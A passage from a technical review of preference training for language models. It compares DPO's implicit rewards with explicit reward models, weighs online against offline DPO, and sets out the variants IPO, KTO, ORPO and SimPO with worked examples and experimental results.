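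The explicit reward also did clearly better on new pairs from UltraFeedback itself, where Lin and colleagues had found little difference on average. Razin, Lin and colleagues say this is because new responses from the same dataset express similar content in different words, so they resemble a token-level shift. The studies may disagree because they used different amounts of data. Lin and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of pairs or more, while Razin, Lin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs, which makes it easier for a model to memorise wording. The gap on new pairs from the training dataset may therefore be smaller in ordinary DPO training.

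Under domain shift, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored higher on code (83.0% vs. 75.4%) and RewardBench mathematics (73.7% vs. 51.3%), while the two were level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward again scored higher on code (74.0% vs. 60.4%), but both scored below 50% on general chat.

These averages depend heavily on one test set. Both the explicit reward's largest lead, after training on RewardMATH, and the implicit reward's largest lead, after training on UltraFeedback, came from the same 200 RewardBench mathematics pairs. The advantage on new domains is also disputed. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. After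 training on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward 62.0%. Neither study explains when an implicit reward will do better on a new domain.

Razin, Lin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to test two other possible causes of the gap. The first was that an implicit reward depends on hidden embeddings from the middle of a response, which may not reflect its full meaning. To test this, they built an explicit model that averaged the embeddings at all positions, and it behaved like the ordinary explicit model. The second was the reference model in the implicit reward, but removing it also made little difference.

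They also tested a generative reward model, which reads a response and answers whether it is correct. Its reward is the probability of the token "Yes". After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, almost the same as the explicit model. This is useful evidence because the generative model and the implicit reward both use token probabilities, but only the implicit reward depends directly on the probabilities of the words in the response.

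### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

A rival explanation is that DPO gives the model a harder task. A separate reward model only has to recognise good responses. Under DPO, raising a response's implicit reward means making that response more likely, so the model seems to have to learn to write good responses too, and finding a solution is often much harder than checking one.

Theorem 1 in the same study shows that this argument is flawed. Suppose every response to a task is either correct or incorrect, and a new policy multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), where δ is any positive number, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new policy's implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one, so it separates the two perfectly. But the policy's total probability of writing a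 correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 1, the odds of a correct response rise by a factor of about 22,000, so even a model whose implicit reward ranks responses perfectly solves the problem only about once in 45,000 attempts. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a response can have a high reward and still be very rare.

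The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that a network can represent it or that DPO will find it. Razin, Lin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a task in which finding an answer is hard but checking it is easy. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid route and one invalid one.

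On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%, a difference of two or three pairs. When the researchers asked the DPO-trained models to write one route for each training and test network, none of the routes was valid. The models might occasionally succeed if given more than one attempt per network, but they were clearly far better at judging routes than at writing them.

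This result concerns ranking accuracy. The difficulty of writing could still affect the quality of the policy's responses, as Swamy and colleagues propose.

### Capacity and rare tokens

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, defends a version of the rival explanation. It argues that DPO generalises worse because generating a good answer is harder than telling good answers from bad ones. It also argues that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient.

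The first argument conflicts with Theorem 1 and the Hamiltonian-cycle test, at least as an explanation of ranking accuracy. The capacity argument could still be right, because a policy that judges perfectly but rarely writes correct answers may exist and yet be too complicated for a particular network. The capacity argument resembles the earlier one that a policy must also represent the value of every unfinished response. But a lack of capacity can't easily explain the gaps that Razin, Lin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback, because both kinds of reward fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. Capacity may matter more for datasets too large to memorise.

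Rare tokens can distort a score based on log-probabilities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two models' log-probabilities as an implicit reward and searches the whole vocabulary for the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The search turned up junk tokens that neither model would ever write, because small changes in a tiny probability can produce a large score. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to a token's log-probability, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 0.7. The study corrects for this by multiplying each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first score to 0.0000035 and the second to 0.21. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary responses, which contain fewer such tokens, but it could matter when a policy scores text that it would be very unlikely to write.

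The workshop paper's remedy is to remove the softmax, the step that turns token scores into probabilities that add up to one. The researchers report that this makes the implicit reward more effective, but it can't solve the problem in Theorem 2. When two single-token responses answer the same prompt, the softmax, in log terms, subtracts the same amount from both token scores, so removing it leaves their difference unchanged. Any benefit must come from longer responses, where the subtracted amounts differ once the texts diverge. The resulting score is also no longer tied to the policy's probabilities, so the change is better suited to building a judge than to training a policy with DPO.

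### Judging the policy's own responses

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only partly shows how well a reward performs during further training, because the policy begins to write responses that were rare in the data, and the reward must also score those. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimised policy's responses. A held-out test set drawn from the original data doesn't measure this gap.

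*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that different response pairs contribute different gradients, so it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong as well as how many. Two judges could each be right 80% of the time, but one might make scattered mistakes while the other always favours confident answers. Training against the second would steadily push the policy towards overconfidence.

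Lin and colleagues tested the two rewards on a policy's own responses by using them to label new training data. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then sampled eight responses from this policy for each prompt in a new set, and paired the responses that each reward scored highest and lowest for further DPO training. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

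| Source of labels | Before DPO | After first DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Labels from the explicit reward added 3.8 points over two rounds, while labels from the implicit reward added 1.0. The experiment involved one small model and one benchmark, but it suggests a modest gap in accuracy between the two rewards can make a large difference to what the policy learns. Ultra-DPO's implicit reward also agreed only weakly with GPT-5.2 on new responses, which suggests it does not judge them reliably.

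Explicit rewards may also give reinforcement learning a stronger signal. Reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's responses. In experiments by Razin, Lin and colleagues, explicit rewards separated the scores of paired responses more widely than implicit rewards did, even after the researchers adjusted for the overall spread of the scores. On new UltraFeedback pairs, the average difference was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones.

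### Later tests and attempts to close the gap

Zhou and Li (2026) found a similar gap on a different kind of task with *RMGAP*, a benchmark that tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, along with prompts that each call for one of the responses. For instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

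The benchmark includes an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy from the Tülu 3 family, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO policy 55.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When picking the best of four responses, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li tested existing models instead of training their own, so differences in training could account for some of the gap. Even the best of the 24 models they tested picked the right response only about half the time, so explicit rewards also generalise poorly to this task.

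Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tried to improve the implicit reward by changing how it is trained. They worked on mathematical reasoning, where a judge needs to find the step where a solution goes wrong. The implicit reward can do this in principle, because it is a sum of one term per token. But ordinary training constrains only the total for a complete response, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well. Some of these divisions reward formatting or other accidental features of successful solutions.

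Their method trains the running total at every point in the solution, using only a label for whether the final answer is correct. After t tokens, the score is

(β / t) × sum of log[ π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far) ] over the first t tokens

Training pushes this score above a set margin throughout successful solutions and below the negative of that margin throughout unsuccessful ones. An early step in an unsuccessful solution may be sound, but across many solutions the score should come to reflect how often solutions that start the same way reach a correct answer.

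With Qwen3-0.6B, the method raised the F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, from 27.8 out of 100 with a DPO-trained reward to 39.1. Accuracy at selecting the best complete solution rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. GRPO training with the new reward produced a policy that averaged 16.3% accuracy over eight attempts, compared with 14.0% for the DPO-trained reward.

Gao, Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in what developers train the log-ratio to represent, not in using the log-ratio as a reward. Their results support this for locating errors in reasoning. But they compare the new implicit reward only with another implicit reward, so they don't show that it matches an explicit reward model. They also don't test whether it handles paraphrases better.

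## Why does training on the model's own fresh samples usually work better?

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses even as the policy becomes less like the models that generated them. Online DPO trains on responses the policy has just generated. It has produced a better model than offline DPO in most comparisons, even when the judge of the new responses was trained on the same preference pairs that offline DPO used.

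### Online DPO, step by step

A round of online DPO has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, ranks the responses to each prompt.
3. The best response becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one.
4. A training step on the DPO loss updates the policy, which then writes responses to the next batch.

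If four responses score 2.1, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.8, the first and last form the pair and the other two go unused.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented a simple way to train on the model's own fresh samples in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The policy writes two responses and a language model picks the better one, so there is no need to train a reward model. In human evaluations on several tasks, this method outperformed both offline methods and RLHF.

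"Online" and "on-policy" have slightly different meanings, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Training is online if it keeps collecting new data, and on-policy if the responses come from the current model. Training on a fixed dataset written by the SFT model is therefore offline, but its first step is on-policy.

Fresh samples let training correct its own side effects. If probability moves to responses that nobody compared, those responses start to appear among the samples. If the judge ranks them last, the next update makes them less likely.

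### When a response is missing from the data

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analysed this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how fully the data include the responses a policy might come to produce.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each, and response C a probability of one in a million. A dataset sampled from this model will almost certainly contain only A and B. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and β is 1. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A is 2.72 times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C:

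| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.269 | almost 0 | 0.582 | 0.11 |
| 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0.582 | 6.27 |
| 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.582 | 13.62 |

All three policies fit people's choices perfectly, but the last one is useless if C is nonsense. Classic RLHF can distinguish them because it samples from the policy, so it can measure and penalise the KL divergence. The reward model hasn't seen C either and may overrate it. But even if the rewards are 5 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B, the best policy produces C only 0.008% of the time.

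Song and colleagues turn this into two conditions on how many times more likely a policy can make a response than the reference model does. Global coverage limits this ratio for every policy that training could produce. Local coverage limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, then

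- DPO falls short of the best policy by at most the order of C_global × √ε
- classic RLHF falls short by at most the order of C_local × √ε

where C_global and C_local are the two limits. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller. Song and colleagues also prove that without global coverage, a policy can have accurate implicit rewards on the reference model's responses and still score minus infinity on the RLHF objective. The infinity arises because their proof gives the missing response a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models give every response some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

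The guarantee for RLHF requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. If they stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, so the protection weakens as β falls. With β at 0.1, a reward of 2.3 for C would be enough to make the policy write it half the time. RLHF therefore still needs a reward model that doesn't greatly overrate unfamiliar responses.

The theorem shows that bad policies can fit the data, but it doesn't show that DPO will find one. What a network learns about A and B also affects C, sometimes helpfully. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with preference data on only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even though it wasn't in the data. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, so the data contained no information about the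 missing responses. DPO still made those responses more likely on average, although they could be arbitrarily bad.

Song and colleagues proposed HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than PPO's, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

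### The timing of the samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four datasets, using the IPO loss for both. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges, and models with 770 million parameters learned from its labels. Online training generally achieved higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on every dataset. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

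Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training works better because its data are more varied. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy had the same data as the online one, yet on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. It came close to the online policy only on a set of chatbot conversations. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but performance fell sharply once the shuffling passed a certain point.

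The order of the pairs therefore matters as well as their content. A pair seems most useful when the policy is likely to write similar responses. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' argument, because shuffling the pairs alters how the policy changes during training, and the policy may drift towards responses that none of the pairs contain.

Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap between online and offline training either. When Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model offline on responses from the final online policy, it improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training only slowly.

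In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when fresh samples matter, using tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In one task, shorter responses were always better, but the reference model rarely wrote very short ones. PPO learned faster and reached shorter responses when it used fresher samples, and online DPO beat offline DPO. In another task, the best length was the average length in the dataset, which the reference model already produced often. Freshness made little difference there, and all the methods performed similarly.

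Fresh samples help in the first task because the policy can improve in stages. The shortest responses in each round become the target, so the policy writes shorter ones in the next round, and some of those are shorter still. A fixed dataset only compares the policy's original responses.

### A puzzle about information

When a reward model learns from the same pairs as offline DPO, neither fitting it nor sampling new responses from the policy can add information about what people want, and fitting it may lose some. The equivalence theorem also implies that online training and offline DPO should do equally well under ideal conditions. Swamy and colleagues designed their experiments to find out why online training does better anyway.

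They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one extra layer to output a score, and was trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of training steps.

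Online DPO had a clearly higher win rate than offline DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and the result was better than after a second offline pass. The gap in win rate stayed fairly steady at 10 to 12 points, even when the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset.

The human-labelled summaries had come from a variety of other policies. For the online method, Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries from the starting policy. To save computation, they did this only once, rather than resampling during training as online methods usually do. A single batch of the model's own responses was therefore enough to beat offline DPO.

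The information argument limits what an ideal learner could extract from the pairs, but real training may extract much less. Presenting the same information in another form could therefore still help. The puzzle doesn't arise when the judge has information that the pairs don't contain. A language model with its own knowledge, or a program that checks mathematical answers, provides new information about each fresh response.

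### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six hypotheses. One, favoured by Tang and colleagues, is that on-policy samples are inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues argue against it but did not test it experimentally. They object that the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, and that one could in principle compute the best policy from that reward model without any sampling, though in practice this would mean covering an astronomical number of responses. Their objection shows that the hypothesis lacks a mechanism, but not that it is false.

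If Song and colleagues are right, a proper KL penalty should close the gap, but HyPO didn't fully close it. SimPO also performs well on several benchmarks without any reference model. Swamy and colleagues add that both methods in their experiments used the same regularisation. This last point is weaker, because DPO's constraint acts through the responses in the training pairs, so changing those responses can change how well the constraint works.

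Extra samples may also make the best policy easier to find, even if they add no information, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier to solve. If so, adding more samples should improve the results further. But when researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, the win rate barely changed. This doesn't support the hypothesis, though the benefit may already have levelled off.

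Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. If so, online DPO's advantage over offline DPO should disappear when the data are narrow. To test this, the researchers replaced the human-labelled pairs with pairs of summaries from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO. But a round of online DPO after offline DPO still improved the policy, which counts against the hypothesis.

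In this test, a dataset written by the starting model was as good as fresh samples for the first round. The online advantage returned only after the policy had changed.

The fifth hypothesis is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways to score responses, using an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without the reference model. The explicit model was best at predicting preferences on held-out pairs, and the ordinary implicit reward was worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. The hypothesis is partly right, but it doesn't explain why the explicit model was already ahead on the held-out pairs, where the kinds of response were familiar, even though all three used the same starting model and data.

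### A simple judge and a narrower search

The remaining hypothesis is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must know which way to turn at every junction.

Neural networks can often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. The first stage of classic RLHF may therefore find a simple reward model that fits the preference pairs well. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for a simple reward model. DPO searches all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward model.

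Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this claim. They show that RLHF returns the same policy as a likelihood-based method restricted to policies optimal for simple judges, provided that the policy class contains the best policy for the simple judge RLHF learns and certain other conditions hold. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction directly, but RLHF's two stages offer a way to impose it indirectly.

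Besides the equivalence theorem's assumptions, the hypothesis assumes that training finds simple rewards more easily. With unlimited data, the advantage of fresh samples should vanish, because the preference pairs alone would determine the best policy.

The hypothesis predicts that online DPO should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. The researchers tested this in two ways:

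- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, writing a summary should be about as simple as judging one. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Matching a reference summary.** The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words match a human-written one. A perfect judge would need to know the human-written summary, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

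They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at choosing summaries as reward models of the policy's size. This suggests that judging ordinary summaries is fairly simple.

These are the study's most informative tests, but their results could have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a dataset can cover them better. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model may have failed to learn the score, in which case its labels would have been of little use to any method. The gap stayed steady across dataset sizes, but that doesn't help decide between the explanations. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset was too small for the gap to start closing.

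The experiment with pairs from the SFT model also fits the hypothesis less well than they suggest. Online DPO also had a reward model there, but it did no better than offline DPO in the first round. A simple judge may be useful mainly because it can label responses that aren't in the original data.

### Does the Hamiltonian-cycle test refute this?

In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues, DPO-trained models judged routes well but wrote no valid ones. This result refutes only the cruder claim that a policy must learn to write well before it can judge well. Swamy and colleagues come close to that claim when they argue that learning an implicit reward amounts to learning the policy itself. They use this argument to explain why implicit rewards predicted held-out preferences less accurately, but that lower accuracy needs another explanation, such as the implicit reward's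 dependence on exact wording.

The experiment barely tests the claim about a narrower search, which concerns the quality of what the policy writes. Razin, Lin and colleagues didn't train a policy with their explicit reward model, so they couldn't show whether it would have written more valid routes than DPO's. Reinforcement learning might have failed too, because a policy that never samples a valid route gets no useful signal from even a perfect reward model. A fair test would compare online and offline training from the same preference pairs, on a task where the starting model occasionally succeeds.

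### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Generating new responses after every update is slow. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when the samples are slightly out of date. In the paper's semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy writes the responses and receives the latest parameters only every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy is never updated, so that all the responses come from the starting model.

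They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on math and on ordinary user requests. A program checked the math answers, and an existing reward model scored the other responses. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
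| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, samples up to 100 steps old were as good as new ones. On user requests, updating every five steps came close to fully online training, but updating every ten steps lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points. Updating every 100 steps (s = 100) made training on user requests too unstable to use, perhaps because the dataset had only 1,000 prompts and the model went through all of them every 32 steps.

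Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, with each ahead on some tests. The offline responses came from the starting model and were labelled by the same source as the online ones, so neither a mismatched dataset nor a better judge can explain the gap between online and offline training. The most likely cause is that the offline samples went out of date as the model changed. The results cover only one starting model.

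Using slightly stale samples lets separate processors generate all the responses for the next s steps in parallel while the policy trains. Tajwar and colleagues found that reusing samples can also work, with PPO performing about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. PPO's clipping limits the effect of samples that the policy has moved away from. A method that imitated the best of several samples, without this protection, improved with a second update on each batch but did worse with too many.

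Fresh samples alone don't make training stable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly. In mathematics, responses sometimes became extremely short when the reference model stayed fixed, and the policy's choice of words became much less varied. On user requests, responses tended to grow longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the mathematics runs, where the chosen responses didn't lose much probability and adding the SFT loss didn't help.

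### Does on-policy training forget less?

Preference training can make a model worse at things it already did well. On-policy training might reduce this forgetting because it adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already tends to write, while learning from unfamiliar responses may require larger changes. Tang and colleagues' results indirectly support this. Online training achieved a higher win rate than offline training at the same distance from the SFT model, so it could reach a given win rate while changing the model less.

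HyPO provides a more direct comparison, although it uses fresh samples only to measure KL divergence. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of ten. DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, both methods lost about a percentage point, so HyPO had almost no advantage there.

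Fully online training can still cause severe forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with online DPO on mathematics, on user requests, or on both:

| Training data | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| User requests only | 35.0% | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then user requests | 33.3% | 61.2 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3 |
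| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1 |

Training on mathematics first and user requests second left the model much worse at mathematics than when it started. The reverse order caused no such loss. A judge that scores general quality may not penalise mathematical mistakes, and fresh samples cannot protect an ability that neither the prompts nor the judge tests. Mixing the two kinds of prompt preserved most of the gains in both areas.

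The researchers didn't run the same sequence with offline DPO, so these results can't show which method forgets more. Zhao and colleagues say that preserving useful behaviour from one training stage to the next remains an open problem.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

Offline data can work as well as fresh samples when the reference model already often writes the best kind of response, as in Tajwar and colleagues' task where the target was a response of average length. Offline data can also be enough for one round of training if the starting model wrote it, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiment with SFT summaries. Online training has less to improve when responses are very short. On Tang and colleagues' chatbot conversations, even imitating the winning responses offline worked about as well as imitating them online.

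Fresh samples can also be the worse choice when a task is too hard for the current policy. Online DPO needs one response that is better than another. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics training, about half the prompts in each batch gave no usable pair because the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. If every answer is wrong, the model can instead learn from an existing correct solution that it would be unlikely to find by sampling. Zhao and colleagues identify this as a strength of off-policy data. Developers can then switch to fresh samples once the model succeeds often enough for its own answers to form usable pairs.

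## How do DPO, its variants and PPO compare in controlled tests?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, and they usually report that the new version beats the original. These reports use different models, data and benchmarks, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. A controlled test changes only the algorithm. The largest such test of DPO variants found no loss that reliably beat plain DPO, and its ranking of methods changed with model size, the benchmark and the rule for scoring answers.

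### Four ways to change the loss

The four best-known variants are IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Their losses are easier to compare using two quantities defined for any response: ℓ, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and a, the policy's average log-probability per token. As before, + marks the chosen response and − the rejected one.

| Method | Loss | Fault in DPO that it addresses |
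|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) ) | |
| IPO | ( ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ − 1/(2β) )² | β loses its effect when preferences look unanimous |
| KTO | Good response: 1 − σ( β(ℓ − z) ); bad response: 1 − σ( β(z − ℓ) ) | DPO needs pairs |
| ORPO | −a⁺ − λ log σ( log odds⁺ − log odds⁻ ) | DPO needs a separate SFT stage and a reference model |
| SimPO | −log σ( β(a⁺ − a⁻) − γ ) | The implicit reward doesn't match how the model generates text |

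### IPO and unanimous preferences

If annotators always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss then keeps falling as A becomes more likely relative to B, and the best policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a small dataset can create this problem even when people disagree. With only one judgement per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Even with three annotators per pair, if 80% of people prefer A, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it.

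Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the policy a fixed target instead. Its loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 1/(2β), so a larger β always keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities and everyone prefers A. The best policy under IPO gives A a probability of 0.99 when β is 0.1, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.52 when β is 5. Under DPO, the probability is 1 in all three cases.

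Classic RLHF has the same weakness in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because reward models don't fit the preferences perfectly, so the differences in reward stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early also helps.

Their experiments involved three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, the data contained a single comparison of each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO learned to always choose A, however strong the regularisation, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong. In language models, IPO's win rates declined less than DPO's in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier, but that doesn't mean IPO's best policy is better than DPO's.

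### KTO and feedback without pairs

Much of the feedback companies can collect cheaply is a thumbs up or down on a single response. DPO can't use this feedback without a second response to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each response. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

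In KTO, the reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss falls as a good response's log-ratio rises above z or a bad response's log-ratio drops below it. Measuring z properly would require new samples from the policy, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt. Developers can weight good and bad responses differently, which helps when one kind is much rarer than the other.

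KTO also gives less weight than DPO to examples the policy appears to get wrong. When DPO's implicit reward puts the rejected response five points above the chosen one, the pair gets a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under KTO, a good response whose scaled log-ratio is five points below the reference point gets a weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. The low weight protects the policy from mislabelled responses, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also keep the policy from learning from difficult examples that matter.

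KTO was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, with each pair split into one good and one bad response. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The gain was largest for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, which solved 40.0% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the methods differed by less than half a point.

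KTO may even have been at a disadvantage in some of these tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for both methods unless they stated otherwise, but found that KTO usually works best with a rate two to ten times higher. Later comparisons that use the same settings for every method can be unfair for the same reason.

### ORPO and the separate SFT stage

Developers usually fine-tune a model on good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) before they apply DPO. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model only on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF made the rejected responses more likely too. Both kinds of response were conversational in style, and the SFT loss contains nothing that makes the rejected ones less likely.

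Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference optimization in one stage. Its loss adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response to a second term, weighted by λ, that compares the odds of the two responses. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the response's typical token probability, exp(a). If p is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second term is −log(1.5 / (1.5 + 1)), or 0.51, before multiplying by λ. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main experiments, so the SFT term dominates. ORPO needs no reference model because its loss doesn't use DPO's log-ratios.

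With Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ORPO won 6.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while SFT followed by DPO won 0.8%, barely more than the 0.1% for SFT alone. In a similar test with Llama 2, the model trained with SFT and DPO produced outputs that the researchers couldn't evaluate. These poor results suggest a problem with how the DPO baseline was trained, so the gap is weak evidence that ORPO's loss is better.

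### SimPO and the reward that matches generation

DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but the trained model generates text without the reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that, because of this mismatch, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs after DPO training.

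Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. Without the average, longer responses would score lower because they contain more tokens, and training would have to compensate by inflating their probabilities. SimPO also requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a margin, γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 and a β of 2.0 to 2.5, which is much higher than DPO's usual 0.1 because the reward is an average over tokens rather than a sum.

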